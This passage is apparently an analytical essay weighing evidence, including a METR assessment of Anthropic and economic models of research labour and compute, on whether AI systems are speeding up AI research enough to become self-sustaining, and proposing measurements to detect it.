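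Cunningham and colleagues mention another way to estimate the effect, which points to a lower figure. If a company spends efficiently, the effect of capability on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, multiplied by a number they put at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, the effect would reach 0.15 only if running models took half of the research budget. If it took a fifth, the effect would be 0.03 to 0.06, or a gain of 3% to 6% per point. Companies publish almost nothing about this share, so nobody can complete the calculation.

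These figures are also all averages over a period when the effect was probably rising. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average of 9% over 16 points is compatible with 3% for the early points and 15% for the latest ones. I think the calibration gives us reason to doubt that AI was already well past the threshold in the summer of 2026, but it is almost no help in predicting when AI will reach it.

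### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best outside evidence about how fast AI is now improving at a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

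The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone looking only at released models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

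When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of models matters because a 40% speed-up is much more ordinary than a doubling. METR's overall estimate is still about 2 times, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

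METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the first part, in late 2025. METR also thinks AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Researchers at the company described "signs of life" in this area.

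Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the judgment about AI's share. Outsiders can partly check the arithmetic behind the 1.9, but they must take the 80% on trust. METR also saw, but could not publish, estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks, which Cunningham and colleagues would need to improve their calibration. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

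There are reasons for some trust. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

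Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it had plausibly exceeded that. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

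### Other explanations for the speed-up

The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, suggests that the acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models had no such speedup in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later.

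This is a good explanation of how the acceleration began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability by April and attributed it to reasoning models. The explanation is also consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later, when the first gains from a new training method might have run out. METR thinks AI became the main cause, but its evidence is in the redacted part.

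Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different objection. A researcher whom AI has made faster has more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. That power is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

software progress ∝ (labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (experimental compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

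If both inputs double, progress doubles, and the extra labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Tadepalli's way of counting is better for judging whether acceleration is self-sustaining. Computing power is an outside input in that definition, so a speed-up that needs ever more of it does not count. If the question is instead what would have happened without AI, it is fair to count the chips' contribution as part of AI's effect, on the argument that AI also caused their purchase.

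### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra accepts that AI has roughly doubled the pace and argues that it must then be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. The argument has several steps, each of which adds an assumption:

| Quantity | Speed-up | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 | METR's estimate is right, and AI is the cause |
| Progress in software | 2 to 3 | Training compute grew at its usual rate |
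| Research labour when the acceleration began | 4 to 9 | Labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour sped up |
| Research labour now | About 10 | Ideas have become harder to find since then |

The software figure is higher than 2 because software is only one source of progress. Suppose software and training compute each used to supply 0.5 of a total of 1. If the total is now 2 and compute still supplies 0.5, software must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If software used to supply two thirds of the total, it must now supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3, because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

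The labour figure is higher again because researchers also need to run experiments. If software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute, and compute follows its old trend, then labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much labour.

The last step adjusts for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up. Cotra does not derive the size of this adjustment exactly and calls the tenfold result very uncertain.

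Cotra compares tenfold labour to a bubble in which ten days pass for Anthropic's staff for every day outside. This differs from having ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report from the company's internal models, but that gives it only weak support, for the same reasons that the fourfold figure was weak.

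Small changes in the starting figures change the result a lot, because the steps square and multiply them. If the company's experimental compute had also grown to twice its usual trend, tripling software progress would take 4.5 times the labour instead of nine. If the true acceleration was 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3. With software and training compute contributing equally, software progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast, which would take about 2.7 times the labour. Cotra is right that any overall speed-up from AI assistance implies a larger one for the people it assists, but the evidence is consistent with that larger speed-up being anywhere from about 3 times to well over 10.

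In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use the same report to forecast AI progress. They calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, partly because the gain in research speed from each extra point on the index seems to be growing. They extrapolate from a few months of data at one company, so a wrong baseline or a single jump would distort the forecast.

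### Compute and the limits of parallel work

Cotra's square root assumes that labour can stand in for experimental compute to a moderate degree. A more general formula lets that degree vary:

*R* = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*E*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *R* is research effort, *L* is labour by people or machines and *E* is experimental compute. The number ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. Suppose both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by ten while compute stays where it is:

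| How well labour replaces compute | ρ | Research effort with ten times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | 1 | 5.5 | None |
| Moderately | Close to 0 | 3.2 | None |
| Poorly | −1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Not at all | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

If extra research labor is a poor substitute for running more experiments, millions of brilliant automated researchers would only double the pace of AI progress, because they would spend most of their time waiting for results.

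Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They looked at how AI companies' use of researchers and computing power changed as their relative price changed. The answer depends on the model fitted to the data. Labour replaces compute fairly easily in one version, but hardly at all in another, which assumes that useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading AI models do. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and it is still unclear which version is right.

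METR's result is indirect evidence on this. If labour replaced compute as poorly as in the third row, no amount of AI assistance could have tripled software progress without extra compute for experiments. So if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, either compute is less of a bottleneck than in that row or the company has been buying much more of it, as Tadepalli suspects. Lorica reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

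Training compute may matter in another way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements in algorithms help large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 20 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithm. Raising *T* to 20 as well takes capability to 400. In a world like this, an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would soon stop making progress, however good its ideas were.

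The real situation is probably less severe. Companies have kept expanding their computing power, so they have looked for methods that work well at large scale. A laboratory that could not get more chips would have reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody has tried using thousands of capable agents to search for such methods.

Running more agents at once also brings diminishing returns. In an experiment from July 2026, METR measured how much further spending helped agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the agents quickly take the ones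 within reach and sending more agents to the same tree does little. The curve comes from one run on one task, so it is weak evidence, and better models may find improvements that these agents could not.

Cotra insists on the time bubble because some research has to happen in order, with each experiment's result determining what the next should be. Faster-thinking agents shorten the wait between experiments, while extra agents can only try more things at each stage. Burtsev notes that coordination and limits on parallel work can slow amplification even before the length of the development cycle does.

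### How progress can speed up without sustaining itself

METR's doubling can look inconsistent with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Their own model shows how both could be true. Let *E* be the total elasticity, such as the 0.8 or 1.12 in the invented cases, and let *n* be the rate at which growth in staff and computing power adds to discovery. If *E* is below 1 and stays constant, progress in algorithms settles at a steady rate *g*:

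*g* = *n* / (1 − *E*)

Suppose better models raise *E* from 0.4 to 0.7 while staff and compute keep growing as before. The steady rate doubles, from *n*/0.6 to *n*/0.3. AI causes the entire increase, but the feedback is still well below 1. If the company stopped adding people and chips, *n* would fall to zero and progress would gradually slow.

But by the same formula, the rate doubles again if *E* goes from 0.7 to 0.85, and once more if it reaches 0.925. A company approaching the threshold would see a series of such doublings, each needing a smaller improvement in the feedback than the one before. A single doubling is therefore as consistent with approaching the threshold as with a permanent move to a new steady pace.

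The two studies also cover different periods. The 9% estimate uses models and surveys from the first half of 2026, while METR worked with internal models up to October. If staff's gains rose from fourfold to twelvefold in between, and the models improved by fewer than eight points, the increase would be more than 15% per point. But both figures are self-reported and describe labour rather than research as a whole, so this calculation can't show that Anthropic has passed the threshold.

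Money provides a further loop. Better models earn more revenue and attract more investment. That money pays for more chips, which are used to build better models. This could keep progress accelerating even if the loop through research stayed below 1. But this loop depends on customers, investors and chip factories, and is much slower than one inside a laboratory. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026.

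### What would show that it had begun

To show that gains in AI feed further gains, researchers would need to see the pace of progress keep rising across several generations of models, after subtracting the effect of growth in staff and computing power. A steeper line on a benchmark chart would not be enough, since it could come from more chips, a new training method or a one-time boost from AI assistance. Companies already have most of the necessary figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the compute used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving, and the shares of research spending that go to people, experiments and running AI models.

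The hardest quantity to measure is how much an extra point of capability adds to research. A company could measure it by randomly assigning some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing what they achieve over a few months. The comparison would have to count useful results rather than merged code. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a difference of more than 15% per index point would put the company past the threshold.

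A similar experiment could vary how much computing power each team gets. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a manager expected 10% more progress from doubling either alone but 100% more from doubling both, compute would be a serious bottleneck for automated research.

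Burtsev would also measure the length of each development cycle, the fraction of AI's contributions that reach the next model, and how much companies gain from one another's work. These have to be measured repeatedly, because *R* can rise above 1 for a while and then fall as the ideas within one approach run out.

The clearest test could come if a company's chip supply and research staff stopped growing for a year. With only ordinary assistance from AI, the company's progress would slow, so progress that kept speeding up would be strong evidence that gains in AI were producing further gains.
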